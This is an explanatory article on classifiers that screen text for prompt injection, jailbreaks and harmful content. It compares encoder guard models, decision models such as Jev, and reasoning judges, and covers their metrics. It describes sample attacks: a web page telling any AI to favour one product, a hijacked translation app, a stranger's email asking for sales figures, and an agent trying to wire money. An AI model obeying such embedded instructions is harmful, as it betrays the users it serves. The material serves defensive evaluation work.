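# Safe-or-unsafe classifiers for detecting prompt injection and harmful content

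## What these classifiers look for and how they are scored

A verdict-only classifier is a model that can return only an answer from a fixed set, here "safe" or "unsafe", usually with a probability. Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, use these classifiers to screen incoming text. The classifier, which is usually much smaller than the main model, checks each text, and the product acts on the verdict. Any model that does this screening is called a guard model, whatever form its answer takes. The main alternative to a verdict-only classifier is a free-form judge, a general language model that is asked to assess the same text and writes its answer, and often its reasoning, in ordinary words.

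Guard models look for harmful content and for attempts to take control of the main model. Products often combine both tasks, but a classifier that is good at one can be poor at the other.

### Injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests

The simplest case is a request for harmful content with no trick in the wording, such as asking a chatbot to write a cruel message to send to a classmate. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives violence, pornography, hate speech and illegal information as examples of such content. Microsoft, whose Foundry platform supplies ready-made classifiers to developers, sorts harmful content into hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and lists attacks on the model separately.

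A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose the chatbot declines to write the cruel message, and the user asks again, this time for a line that a bully might speak in a play. The user wants the same thing as before and has changed only the wrapping. (A playwright might send the identical request in good faith, which is one reason these classifiers raise false alarms.)

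Prompt injection is text intended to make a model follow instructions that its operator or user did not give. It works because an application combines its developer's instructions and outside text into a single input, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the two. Willison (2025), who coined the name in 2022, explains it in his blog series *Prompt injection* by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and a poorly written program runs them. In his harmless example, a user asks a translation app for a poem about a pirate and gets the poem instead of a translation. This is a direct injection because it comes from the person using the app.

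An indirect injection appears in a web page, file or message that the model reads on someone's behalf. The model card for Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), an early and widely used open classifier, gives a mild example in which a website owner adds a sentence asking any AI that reads the page to recommend one product over all others. A shopper who asks an assistant for advice does not see this sentence.

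*SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. The pirate poem is an injection but not a jailbreak, because models aren't trained to refuse poems about pirates. The line for the play is a jailbreak but not an injection when it is sent to a model with no application around it, because there are no application instructions to override. The cruel message, asked for openly, is neither. A text can also be both. Willison points out that many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the developer's written instructions, so overriding those instructions is also a way to get forbidden content.

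An email asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures is an attack if it comes from a stranger, even though it contains nothing offensive and reads like ordinary office email. Willison warns that a product sold as injection detection but trained on jailbreaks may block embarrassing requests and let that email through.

Vendors also define these terms differently in their product labels. The "jailbreak" label on Meta's 2024 classifier covered explicit attempts to override an application's instructions, including attempts to make it reveal them, which *SoK* would class as injection. Microsoft sorts attacks by attacker, with "user prompt attacks" coming from the user and "document attacks" from third parties. Two detectors with scores for "jailbreaks" may therefore have been tested on rather different kinds of attack.

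The correct label sometimes depends on where the text comes from. In *Model is extremely sensitive to the word "ignore"*, a public discussion of the first Prompt Guard, a user posting as mstachow reported that the model scored the sentence "I don't think he will ignore you" as 100% injection. Meta's maintainers conceded that the model was oversensitive to the word, but explained that the injection label was meant for text from tools and web pages, and that developers should disregard it when screening what users type. mstachow then gave the example of a business proposal that describes itself as too good to ignore. The phrase is harmless when a user types it in conversation, but it might sway a model that is ranking a set of proposals, and the maintainers agreed that a flag would be useful there.

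The successor model, described in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, dropped the separate injection label and returns only "benign" or "malicious". Two labels are simpler to use, but a developer who wants to screen web pages more strictly than user messages now needs another method, such as setting a different score cut-off for each.

### Where a classifier sits and what follows a flag

A chatbot has two obvious places for a classifier, before the main model and after it. An agent, meaning a model that can act through tools such as search, email or payments, has more. Microsoft supports classifiers at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the content the tool returns, and the final output.

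The threats a classifier can catch depend on where it runs. Harmful requests, jailbreaks and direct injections arrive in the user's input. Indirect injections arrive in tool results and documents. Meta advised a stricter filter for these because users want freedom in how they phrase things, whereas a web page has little reason to contain instructions to a model, and because an injection in a page can target the user. A check on the output can catch harmful content even when the wording of the request seemed innocent.

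The check on a proposed tool call instead looks for the effect of an attack, so it doesn't need to recognise the attacking text. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent tries both to look up the forecast and to wire money to an unknown recipient. The check flags the payment because it has nothing to do with the question.

Guard models differ in which side of a conversation they can check. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, can check either side, using a different input format for each, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* says the newer injection classifier is designed to screen only prompts, not a model's responses. Classifiers can also run at different times. OpenAI's toolkit has one stage that runs before the main model and another that runs in parallel with it. The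 parallel stage hides the classifier's delay, but the main model computes some answers that the application then discards.

Developers decide separately what an application does after a flag, and that decision affects how much harm a mistake does. The usual default is to block. In OpenAI's toolkit, a flag stops execution unless the developer handles it differently. For tool calls and their results, OpenAI's default is instead to reject the flagged item and let the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. Microsoft offers an "annotate" mode that records the detection but lets the text through, and suggests it to developers who have trouble with false alarms. An application can also warn the user and let them decide.

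Escalation means sending a slower model or a person the cases that a fast classifier flags or scores with low confidence. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, argue that a useful safeguard has to identify the cases where its confidence is too low for automatic blocking. Wrongly blocking a customer may drive them away, while wrongly escalating their case causes a short delay and the expense of a second review.

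### The scores, from one table

Most classifiers produce a number first and a verdict second. The developer picks a threshold, and the application flags every text that scores above it. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, with a threshold of 0.5, and counts the results. (The figures are invented, but of a kind that vendors report.)

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
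|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless texts | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right. If a classifier flags 950 of 1,000 attacks and 10 of 1,000 harmless texts, its detection rate is 95%, its false-alarm rate is 1%, and its precision is 99% (950 of 960).

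Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and usually the detection rate too, and lowering it does the reverse. A detection rate means very little without the false-alarm rate, since a classifier that flags everything detects every attack.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless texts, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The attacks and harmless texts in the table form a million possible pairs. In 950 × 990 = 940,500 of them, the attack scored above the threshold and the harmless text did not, so the order is right. In 50 × 10 = 500 pairs, the order is wrong. The order of the remaining 59,000 depends on the exact scores, which the table does not record, so the AUROC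 lies between 0.9405 and 0.9995.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly in practice, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no product could use. Akinrele and Gowda tested several detectors on 384 harmful requests and 384 ordinary instructions from datasets that the detectors had not seen in training. Three of them had similar AUROCs of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.87, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% they caught 19%, 34% and 44% of the harmful requests. Those figures are rough, because 1% of the ordinary instructions is only about four texts, but the gap is much larger than one would expect from the AUROCs.

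A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often texts are unsafe, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are unsafe. A classifier can rank texts well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score from a calibrated classifier, for example, leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the scores too low to read as probabilities. That is acceptable in a product that only blocks texts above a tested threshold, but one that escalates everything between, say, 0.3 and 0.7 as "uncertain" needs roughly calibrated scores.

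### What happens when attacks are rare

The test above used as many attacks as harmless texts, but real traffic contains far fewer attacks. A more realistic test would run 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are attacks, through the same classifier with the same threshold.

There are 1,000 attacks, and the classifier flags 950. There are 999,000 harmless requests, and it flags 1% of them, which is 9,990. That makes 10,940 flags, of which 950 are right, so precision has fallen from 99% to about 9% although nothing about the classifier has changed. In general, with a share $p$ of attacks, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

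$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless $f$ is tiny too. Better detection barely helps, because catching all 1,000 attacks would still leave precision at about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 95%, leaves 999 false alarms and raises precision to about 49%. For 90% of flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be around 0.01%, or one in 10,000 harmless requests.

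The detection rate, the false-alarm rate and AUROC do not depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless texts. Meta gave that as the reason for reporting those three for Prompt Guard. They are a sensible choice for comparing classifiers, but buyers have to work out precision themselves. On jailbreaks from a dataset outside its training data, the 2024 model had a detection rate of 97.5% and a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. If attacks made up 0.1% of traffic, about 2% of its flags would have been correct.

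Precision depends heavily on the assumed attack rate of 0.1%. If attacks made up 1% of traffic, the classifier in the table would have a precision of about 49%, and at 10%, about 91%. The same classifier could therefore be much more precise on a public chatbot under sustained attack than on an internal tool for summarising invoices.

False alarms are more likely with long documents. Prompt Guard accepts up to 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning each one. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, and its errors were independent, about 18% of harmless twenty-segment documents would contain at least one flagged segment.

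The same shift also distorts the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier was perfectly calibrated on the half-and-half test, texts scoring 0.8 included four attacks for every harmless text. In traffic where harmless requests outnumber attacks 999 to 1, and the texts are otherwise similar, only about 0.4% of the requests scoring 0.8 would be attacks. A developer can correct for this only with a decent estimate of how common attacks are.

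A classifier with 9% precision can still work fairly well as a filter for escalation. The slower model or person then has about 11,000 requests to examine instead of a million, and those include 95% of the attacks. Blocking every flagged request would work very badly, because it would turn away more than ten harmless requests for every attack stopped. The 50 missed attacks get through in either case.

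### Three views

Some favor a fixed verdict because a small model with a short list of possible answers is fast enough, and uses little enough compute, to run on every text, and because developers can measure its errors and tune its threshold. Others prefer a judge that reasons in words, arguing that context often determines whether a text is dangerous and that small guard models often perform worse than large general ones, as Yang and colleagues observe. A third group argues that security decisions should not rest on any detector. Willison, who has held this view for years, says that in application security "99% is a failing grade". This group wants developers to build systems in which an attack that gets through can do little damage.

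## The case for a classifier that returns only a verdict

A program can act directly on a fixed verdict, for example by comparing a number with a threshold. If the classifier returns a paragraph of reasoning, something else has to extract the conclusion first. Developers can get a number from a model in several ways, and the method affects what the number means and whether they can change what the classifier looks for without retraining it.

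### An encoder with a two-way output

An encoder is a model that reads a whole text at once and converts it into numbers, but cannot write text. Prompt Guard 2 is an encoder with a small output layer for its two labels. Its larger version has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than a chatbot has. SusFactor, which detects jailbreaks and direct injections, has the same basic design and 560 million parameters. Its maker, 0DIN, runs a bug bounty programme in which security researchers submit attacks that work on commercial AI models.

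SusFactor first splits a text into tokens, up to 512 of them, and represents each as a list of 1,024 numbers. Twenty-four layers then revise these lists, each time adjusting a token's numbers in light of the other tokens. The model averages the lists, which leaves 1,024 numbers for the whole text. A two-layer network reduces those to 256 numbers and then to two, one score for each verdict. Finally, a function called softmax turns the two scores, $z_u$ for unsafe and $z_s$ for safe, into a probability that the text is unsafe:

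$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}$$

Scores of 2.0 and 0.6, for example, give a probability of about 0.80. The output network has roughly 263,000 parameters, less than 0.05% of the total, so nearly everything the classifier has learned about language is in the encoder.

Developers train such a classifier on labelled texts with a penalty called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For an unsafe text, the penalty is 0.11 if the classifier gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. After each batch of texts, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty.

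This penalty also gives some reason to read the output as a probability. Suppose that 80% of texts of a certain kind are unsafe, and the classifier can't tell which ones. If it outputs $p$ for each of them, its average penalty is $-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p$ matches the true share, 0.8. But this assumes that every example counts equally, and 0DIN gave the two classes different weights. If unsafe texts counted double, the penalty would be lowest at 0.89.

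The training set had 68,935 examples, 28% of them malicious. The harmless ones included 25,000 "hard negatives", prompts that resemble attacks and are included to reduce false alarms. Only 3,426 examples came from the bug bounty programme. 0DIN trained an otherwise identical model without them and tested both on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreaks. Without those examples, the AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.733, and the share of attacks missed at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 12% to 78%. An encoder of this kind learns what an attack is from examples, so its quality depends heavily on which ones the developer has collected.

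0DIN ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 through the same tests. On JailbreakBench, with 338 successful jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts, Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.946, close enough to SusFactor's 0.954 that 0DIN does not claim SusFactor is significantly better. On WildGuardTest, a second public benchmark, SusFactor scored 0.878 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.657. 0DIN attributes this gap to injection detectors looking for attack techniques and doing poorly on jailbreaks in natural language.

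That is probably right, but the second test also favors SusFactor. 0DIN used WildGuardTest's labels for whether a request is harmful, and Prompt Guard 2 was never meant to judge that. The benchmark also resembles one of SusFactor's main training sources, as 0DIN acknowledges. Buyers have few neutral figures to compare with a vendor's own. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with Nvidia, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating these models.

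SusFactor has the same 512-token limit as Prompt Guard, so developers have to split longer texts. According to its documentation page *SusFactor*, Mozilla.ai's toolkit cuts them into 510-token pieces that overlap by 50 tokens, scores each piece, and uses the highest score for the whole text. The overlap reduces the chance that a cut will split an attack in two.

### A language model read at a single token

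A developer who wants an encoder to make a different classification has to retrain it. Inan and colleagues at Meta reduced this need in 2023 with Llama Guard. They trained Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, to output "safe" or "unsafe", followed by codes for any categories of harm involved. The input includes a written list of the categories, so a developer can remove or reword one without retraining the model.

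A developer who only wants a verdict from Llama Guard doesn't need it to generate text. A language model produces text one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The application can therefore run the model once over the input, read the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and stop.

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.15. The remaining 0.25 is spread over everything else it could have written, such as a capitalised "Unsafe" or the opening of a sentence. The application discards that 0.25 and rescales the other two so that they add up to 1:

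$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.15} = 0.80$$

Rescaling gives the probability of "unsafe" given that the reply is one of the two permitted words. Developers need to know whether their software rescales scores, because with a threshold of 0.7, the application would flag this text on its rescaled score of 0.80 but not on its raw score of 0.60.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) works in much the same way but adds a middle label, "controversial", for content that some services would forbid and others would allow. For example, it might give a text a probability of 0.35 for unsafe, 0.45 for controversial and 0.20 for safe (invented figures). A children's homework app can add the first two and treat the text as 80% likely to break its rules, while a forum for crime novelists can use only the 0.35. With just two labels, whoever wrote the training data would have decided for both services whether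 controversial content counts as unsafe.

The flexibility requires more computing power. The guard models of this type that 0DIN tested have 7 to 8 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as SusFactor, but not all of them performed better. On WildGuardTest, the WildGuard model reached an AUROC of 0.898, slightly above SusFactor, and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.807, clearly below it.

### A small classifier on a model's hidden states

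The chatbot or agent that the classifier protects has to read the incoming text anyway. As it does so, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called hidden states, and these often contain usable information about whether a request is harmful. A developer can record the hidden states for a few thousand labelled texts and train a very small classifier on them, often just a weighted sum:

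$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of hidden numbers, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For a model with 4,096 hidden numbers per token, the classifier has 4,097 parameters. Running it takes almost no extra compute, because the main model has already computed $h$.

SusFactor's output network also takes hidden states as input, but they come from a separate encoder that 0DIN prepared for the task. Qwen3Guard's streaming version attaches small output layers to the guard model's own last layer. It returns a label at every token, so an application can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

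This design ties the classifier to one model. The developer has to retrain the classifier whenever the model changes and needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet rarely give. The classifier and the model may also fail together, since a text that misleads the model may produce misleading hidden states.

### Decision models

A decision model is a general model that answers typed questions with probabilities and generates no text. The first to attract wide attention was Jev, which TypeSafe AI launched in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by the company's founder, Diogo Almeida (2026), describes it as a function call with "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". By 20 October, Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI had competing products (Saha, 2026, *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*).

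A request to Jev contains a "state", which is the text or data to judge, and one or more questions about it. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes three question types. "Choice" selects from up to 255 options, "Score" places the state on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels, and "Noul" returns the probability that the answer to a yes/no question is yes. Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel and independently.

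Screening for attacks normally uses the yes/no type. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, built an injection detector by putting the untrusted text in the state and asking whether it contained instructions that try to override or redirect the original task. Two short criteria defined what counted as yes and no. They then reworded the question and criteria to get a jailbreak detector and a harmful-content detector from the same model without any training, whereas an encoder would have required a separate project for each.

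Almeida credits a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). Wang and colleagues note that TypeSafe has not published the method's reward or loss function. Anthony Maio's Eve-RLCD is an independent open version that starts from a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, but Jev's training may differ from it.

Eve-RLCD begins with ordinary cross-entropy training on labelled questions. In a second stage, the model draws an answer at random according to its own probabilities, and the training program rewards or penalises the draw. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would train the model to overstate its confidence, as *LightDecision-1* (2026), the report on another decision model, explains. If 80% of a set of texts are unsafe and the model gives "unsafe" a probability of $p$ for each, its chance of drawing the right answer is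 $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The model would therefore learn to label every text in the set unsafe with complete certainty, and it would be wrong about 20% of them.

Eve-RLCD instead uses the reward

$$r = c - p$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the answer it drew. A correct answer earns less if the model was already sure of it, and a confident error costs more than a hesitant one. For the same texts, 80% of them unsafe, the average rewards are as follows.

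| Probability given to "unsafe" | Average reward for drawing "unsafe" | Average reward for drawing "safe" | Effect on the probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | rises |
| 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 | stays put on average |
| 0.95 | 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15 | 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15 | falls |

The general proof is short. Let $q_i$ be the true frequency of answer $i$ and $p_i$ the model's probability for it. The model draws answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, its average reward is then $q_i - p_i$, and the training program moves the parameters by that reward times $\nabla \log p_i$, the direction that makes answer $i$ more likely. Because $p_i \nabla \log p_i = \nabla p_i$, the average update is

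$$\sum_i p_i (q_i - p_i) \nabla \log p_i = \sum_i (q_i - p_i) \nabla p_i$$

This is zero when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. With two answers it simplifies to $2(q - p)\nabla p$, so the update raises a probability that is too low and lowers one that is too high. Eve-RLCD also subtracts from each reward the mean reward of other draws for the same question. This makes training less noisy, and because the other draws are independent, it doesn't change the average update.

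The result depends on the training program treating the reward as a fixed number, even though $p$ appears in it. A procedure that directly maximized the average reward would settle at 0.65 in the example, well below the true 0.80.

It isn't clear how much the second stage adds, since cross-entropy is also lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. However, the two methods weight errors differently and may behave differently on limited data. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of decision models trained on cross-entropy and another form of RLCD, and states that RLCD's contribution is unmeasured because there are no versions of the larger models trained on cross-entropy alone. With either method, the derivation covers only questions like those in training, so the probabilities will be off on live traffic with a different share of attacks, as explained earlier.

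### Training for verdicts, or only forcing the format

A model can return a verdict even if nobody trained it to give verdicts. Carmo (2026), in *Jev in 25 lines of Python*, a blog post meant to deflate the excitement about Jev, shows this with a small general model. Carmo's program describes an email in which payroll asks for a password on a non-company sign-in page, and offers the labels A for legitimate, B for spam and C for phishing. It then reads the model's next-token scores for only those three letters and rescales them to sum to 1. Phishing gets 0.885, spam 0.084 and legitimate 0.031. The program guarantees that the answer will be one of the three labels, but the quality of the answer depends on what the model had already learned.

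Rescaling can also hide a model's failure to answer the question. If a general model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.004 and "safe" 0.001, and puts the other 0.995 on the beginnings of an apology or an explanation, the rescaled probability of "unsafe" is 0.80, as in the Llama Guard example. But the two permitted answers together received only 0.5% of the probability. A developer can catch this by checking that total before rescaling. Current models given a clear instruction mostly keep to the permitted answers. Deußer and colleagues checked two general models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found a median total of 0.997 or more, and at least 0.93 on 99% of questions.

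That study is also the best available test of what the purpose-built product adds. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev and the two general models identical requests from 37 public datasets, reading the general models' output at a single token. Jev scored higher than Gemma on all 37 datasets and higher than Qwen on 27, with one tie. The uncertainty ranges did not overlap on 11 of the datasets where Jev beat Qwen, but they overlapped on every dataset where Qwen beat Jev. Qwen scored higher on the small set of prompt injections. Jev's training data are secret and may include some of the test requests.

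Another experiment isolates the effect of training. According to a Korean summary of *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a general model with 4 billion parameters and no special training correctly answered 188 of 231 public items (81.4%) from a benchmark for decision models. Fine-tuning raised this to 84.0%, which the paper does not report as a statistically significant gain. Fine-tuning a much smaller model barely changed its accuracy on that benchmark but greatly improved its probabilities and its sorting of requests into many categories.

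A developer who already runs a capable general model can get a usable verdict from it in one pass, and much of what vendors advertise comes with the verdict-only format. Special training seems to matter most for small models and for the probabilities. However, companies want to run small models on every message, and they need good probabilities to decide which messages to escalate.

### What a fixed verdict makes easier

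The most mundane advantage is that the application doesn't have to parse a written reply. A free-form judge might write that a message is "probably fine, although the last paragraph is unusual", and the application then needs code to turn that into a decision, plus a rule for replies the code can't interpret. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, lists not needing this step as one of their advantages. The advantage has shrunk because many general models can now return structured output, as Almeida acknowledges in their own comparison. Applications also still need to handle missing verdicts. Mozilla.ai's toolkit, for example, treats the text as unsafe when SusFactor returns no score.

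The adjustable threshold is a bigger advantage. On the dataset of prompt injections, Jev had an AUROC of 0.982, so it ranked nearly all the attacks above the harmless texts. At the standard threshold of 0.5, every text it flagged was an attack, but it flagged only half of the attacks. Deußer and colleagues tested only 116 texts, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, with ranking this good, a lower threshold would catch many more attacks with few false alarms, and changing it takes one line of code.

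On another dataset, of unfair clauses in terms of service, choosing thresholds using 1,000 separate examples raised Jev's F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 with no change to the model. F1 combines detection rate and precision. Saha sees many developers leave the threshold at 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

A judge that writes only "safe" or "unsafe" has no such setting. Its developer can reword the instructions to make it stricter, but can't know in advance how much stricter it will become. A score also lets the developer handle different ranges differently. 0DIN recommends blocking automatically above a strict threshold and sending the middle range to a person. This is sensible because 0DIN estimates that about nine in ten of SusFactor's flags at the default threshold would be false if 1% of traffic were attacks.

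Price is the easiest advantage to quantify. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so screening a million messages of 500 tokens each would cost $21. Almeida says general models cost $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens and about five times that for output. If a judge wrote 100 tokens of reasoning per message, the same job would cost between $200 and $10,000. These are a vendor's figures, and Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove its price isn't subsidised. But Deußer and colleagues paid under $10 for 346,009 requests, which is consistent with the stated price. Wang and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who found that Jev's accuracy was close to GPT-6's on preference and factuality tasks at 0.36% of the cost.

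Writing out reasoning also adds delay, because a model has to produce it one token at a time. Almeida gives Jev's response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for the most capable general models. That comparison is rather generous to Jev, since a general model doesn't have to write anything either if its verdict is read from a single token. SusFactor runs on an ordinary laptop processor, where 0DIN measured 63 milliseconds for a short message and 328 for a full 512 tokens. If an agent makes twenty tool calls in a row and each one is checked, a third of a second per check adds about seven seconds to the task, and three seconds per check adds a minute.

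The last advantage is security, which comes entirely from the limited output. A judge's written explanation can be any text, including a passage copied from the message it is examining. If another model reads that explanation, for example to decide whether to escalate, that model may be exposed to the attacker's words. A yes/no verdict carries one bit of information, and a choice among 255 options carries less than eight. These outputs, and even a probability with two decimal places, are too small to hold an instruction.

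A narrow output does not prevent a wrong verdict, and an attacker who can cause one doesn't need to pass any text through the output. A narrow output can also leak private information, as Wang and colleagues showed by inferring some from Jev's typed answers.

### Whether such a model "can't" hallucinate

Almeida writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". In one sense this is true by construction. If the permitted answers are "billing", "technical" and "delivery", Jev can't name a department that doesn't exist, and a program that needs a number between 0 and 1 will always get one. Almeida calls such errors mathematically impossible.

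Most people use the word more broadly, though, for any confident statement by a model that turns out to be false, and a fixed answer set doesn't prevent those. In the test above, Jev missed half of the injections and returned a well-formed "no" for each one it missed. It was right 67.7% of the time on the hardest part of a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 57.9% of the time on five-way ratings of film reviews. *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of Jev as a detector of network intrusions, rightly says that restricting the answers makes a model easier to build into software, but that its accuracy and the reliability of its probabilities still need testing.

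A wrong verdict can be harder to spot than a wrong essay because it comes with no reasoning to check. The "confidence" value that Jev returns alongside the probabilities for its Choice and Score questions may not help either, because it measures only how concentrated those probabilities are. If one of two options has a probability of 0.80, for example, the confidence is 0.60, which is not the chance that the verdict is right. TypeSafe describes the probabilities themselves as calibrated, but that claim needs to be tested separately for each task.

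A fixed set of answers can also force a classifier to choose one when none fits. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on a dataset of customer requests with 150 categories and an option for requests that belonged to none of them. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of the requests that fit no category. Without the option, it would have put all of them in a wrong category. A safe/unsafe classifier has no such option, so a score near 0.5 may mean either that the text is borderline or that the classifier can't interpret it. SusFactor will still return a score between 0 and 1 for a message in Finnish, although 0DIN has not validated it on languages other than English.

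## The case for a judge that reasons in words

A developer can't tell from a score of 0.80 which rule a message may have broken, or what in the message broke it. A free-form judge can address both questions, and its developer can change the rules by editing a document. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of judges built around this idea. They have about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download and run them.

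### From a written policy to a verdict

The judge takes two inputs, a policy and the text to assess. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and a few short borderline examples. Its sample spam policy permits a welcome message to a new subscriber but not an unsolicited advertisement for a course. The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, although OpenAI's early tests suggested that 400 to 600 works best.

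The model writes its reply in two channels. The first holds its reasoning about how the policy applies, and the second holds only the verdict, in the format the policy specifies. That can be a single character, 0 or 1, or a short structured record with the verdict, the numbers of the broken rules and a rationale of one or two sentences. *AdaGuard* (2026), a more recent judge that assesses the behavior of AI agents, also writes an analysis before naming the rules the agent broke.

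Software then has to find the verdict in the judge's reply. According to its documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, Mozilla.ai's toolkit adds an instruction that makes the reply end in VIOLATION or SAFE, so the program can look for one of those words.

### Rules that a team can edit

An ordinary classifier is trained on labelled examples, not on the policy behind them, so changing the policy means new labels and new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents the judge as a way to avoid this. A gaming forum that decides to screen posts about cheating may have no labelled examples at first, but its staff can write a page of rules the same day and have the judge apply them. They can also test a draft of the rules on old posts to see whether a definition is too broad.

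OpenAI uses an internal judge, Safety Reasoner, in much this way. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns which risks are real. It recommends a reasoning judge when harms are new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, there are too few examples to train one, or good labels with explanations matter more than speed.

Advocates also argue that a judge can weigh context and intent. The sample spam policy has separate labels for text that is spam and text that asks for it. A request to write a sales message with ten links isn't spam, but the sender wants to produce it. A judge can draw this distinction from a sentence in the policy, whereas a trained classifier would need examples of both. However, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that even GPT-5.5, a strong general model, sometimes matched keywords and treated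 a statement that a chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each model was given several policies at once and an answer counted as right only if the labels under all of them were right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model managed this for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, about the same as OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking (43.2%). The general models that OpenAI trained further to make these two judges scored about 32%, so the extra training helped a lot. Safety Reasoner did best at 52.2%, but it still got at least one label wrong on nearly half the texts.

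The same report says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worth the time for "more complex risks". This seems to conflict slightly with OpenAI's advice to use the judge for nuanced subjects, but the two are consistent if the choice depends mainly on how many examples a developer has. If so, the judge is the better choice until the developer has collected enough examples, and perhaps not afterwards.

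### Reasons that a person can read

If the judge gives a rule number and a sentence of explanation with each flagged post, a moderator can check the explanation against the post. The explanations can also reveal a badly drafted rule, if the judge keeps applying it to posts that nobody meant to ban.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained small models to produce such reasons. They gave GPT-4o, a general model, about 127,000 examples from public datasets with their correct labels, and it wrote out reasoning steps that led to those labels. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters then learned to reproduce both the steps and the verdict.

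A second stage concentrated on hard cases. The trained model answered each example several times, and the researchers kept the examples on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For each of these they paired a right answer with a wrong one, reasoning included, and trained the model to lower this penalty:

$$-\alpha \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(\text{right})}{P_0(\text{right})} - \beta \log \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P_0(\text{wrong})}\right)$$

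Here $P$ is the model's probability of writing the whole answer, $P_0$ is the same probability in a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The penalty falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples the model got wrong more often.

Liu and colleagues credit the reasoning with better detection, and they also tested whether people could use it. They showed three annotators GuardReasoner's verdict and reasoning in cases where it disagreed with a benchmark's label. After the annotators corrected the labels, the 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 rose from 84.1% to 91.0%.

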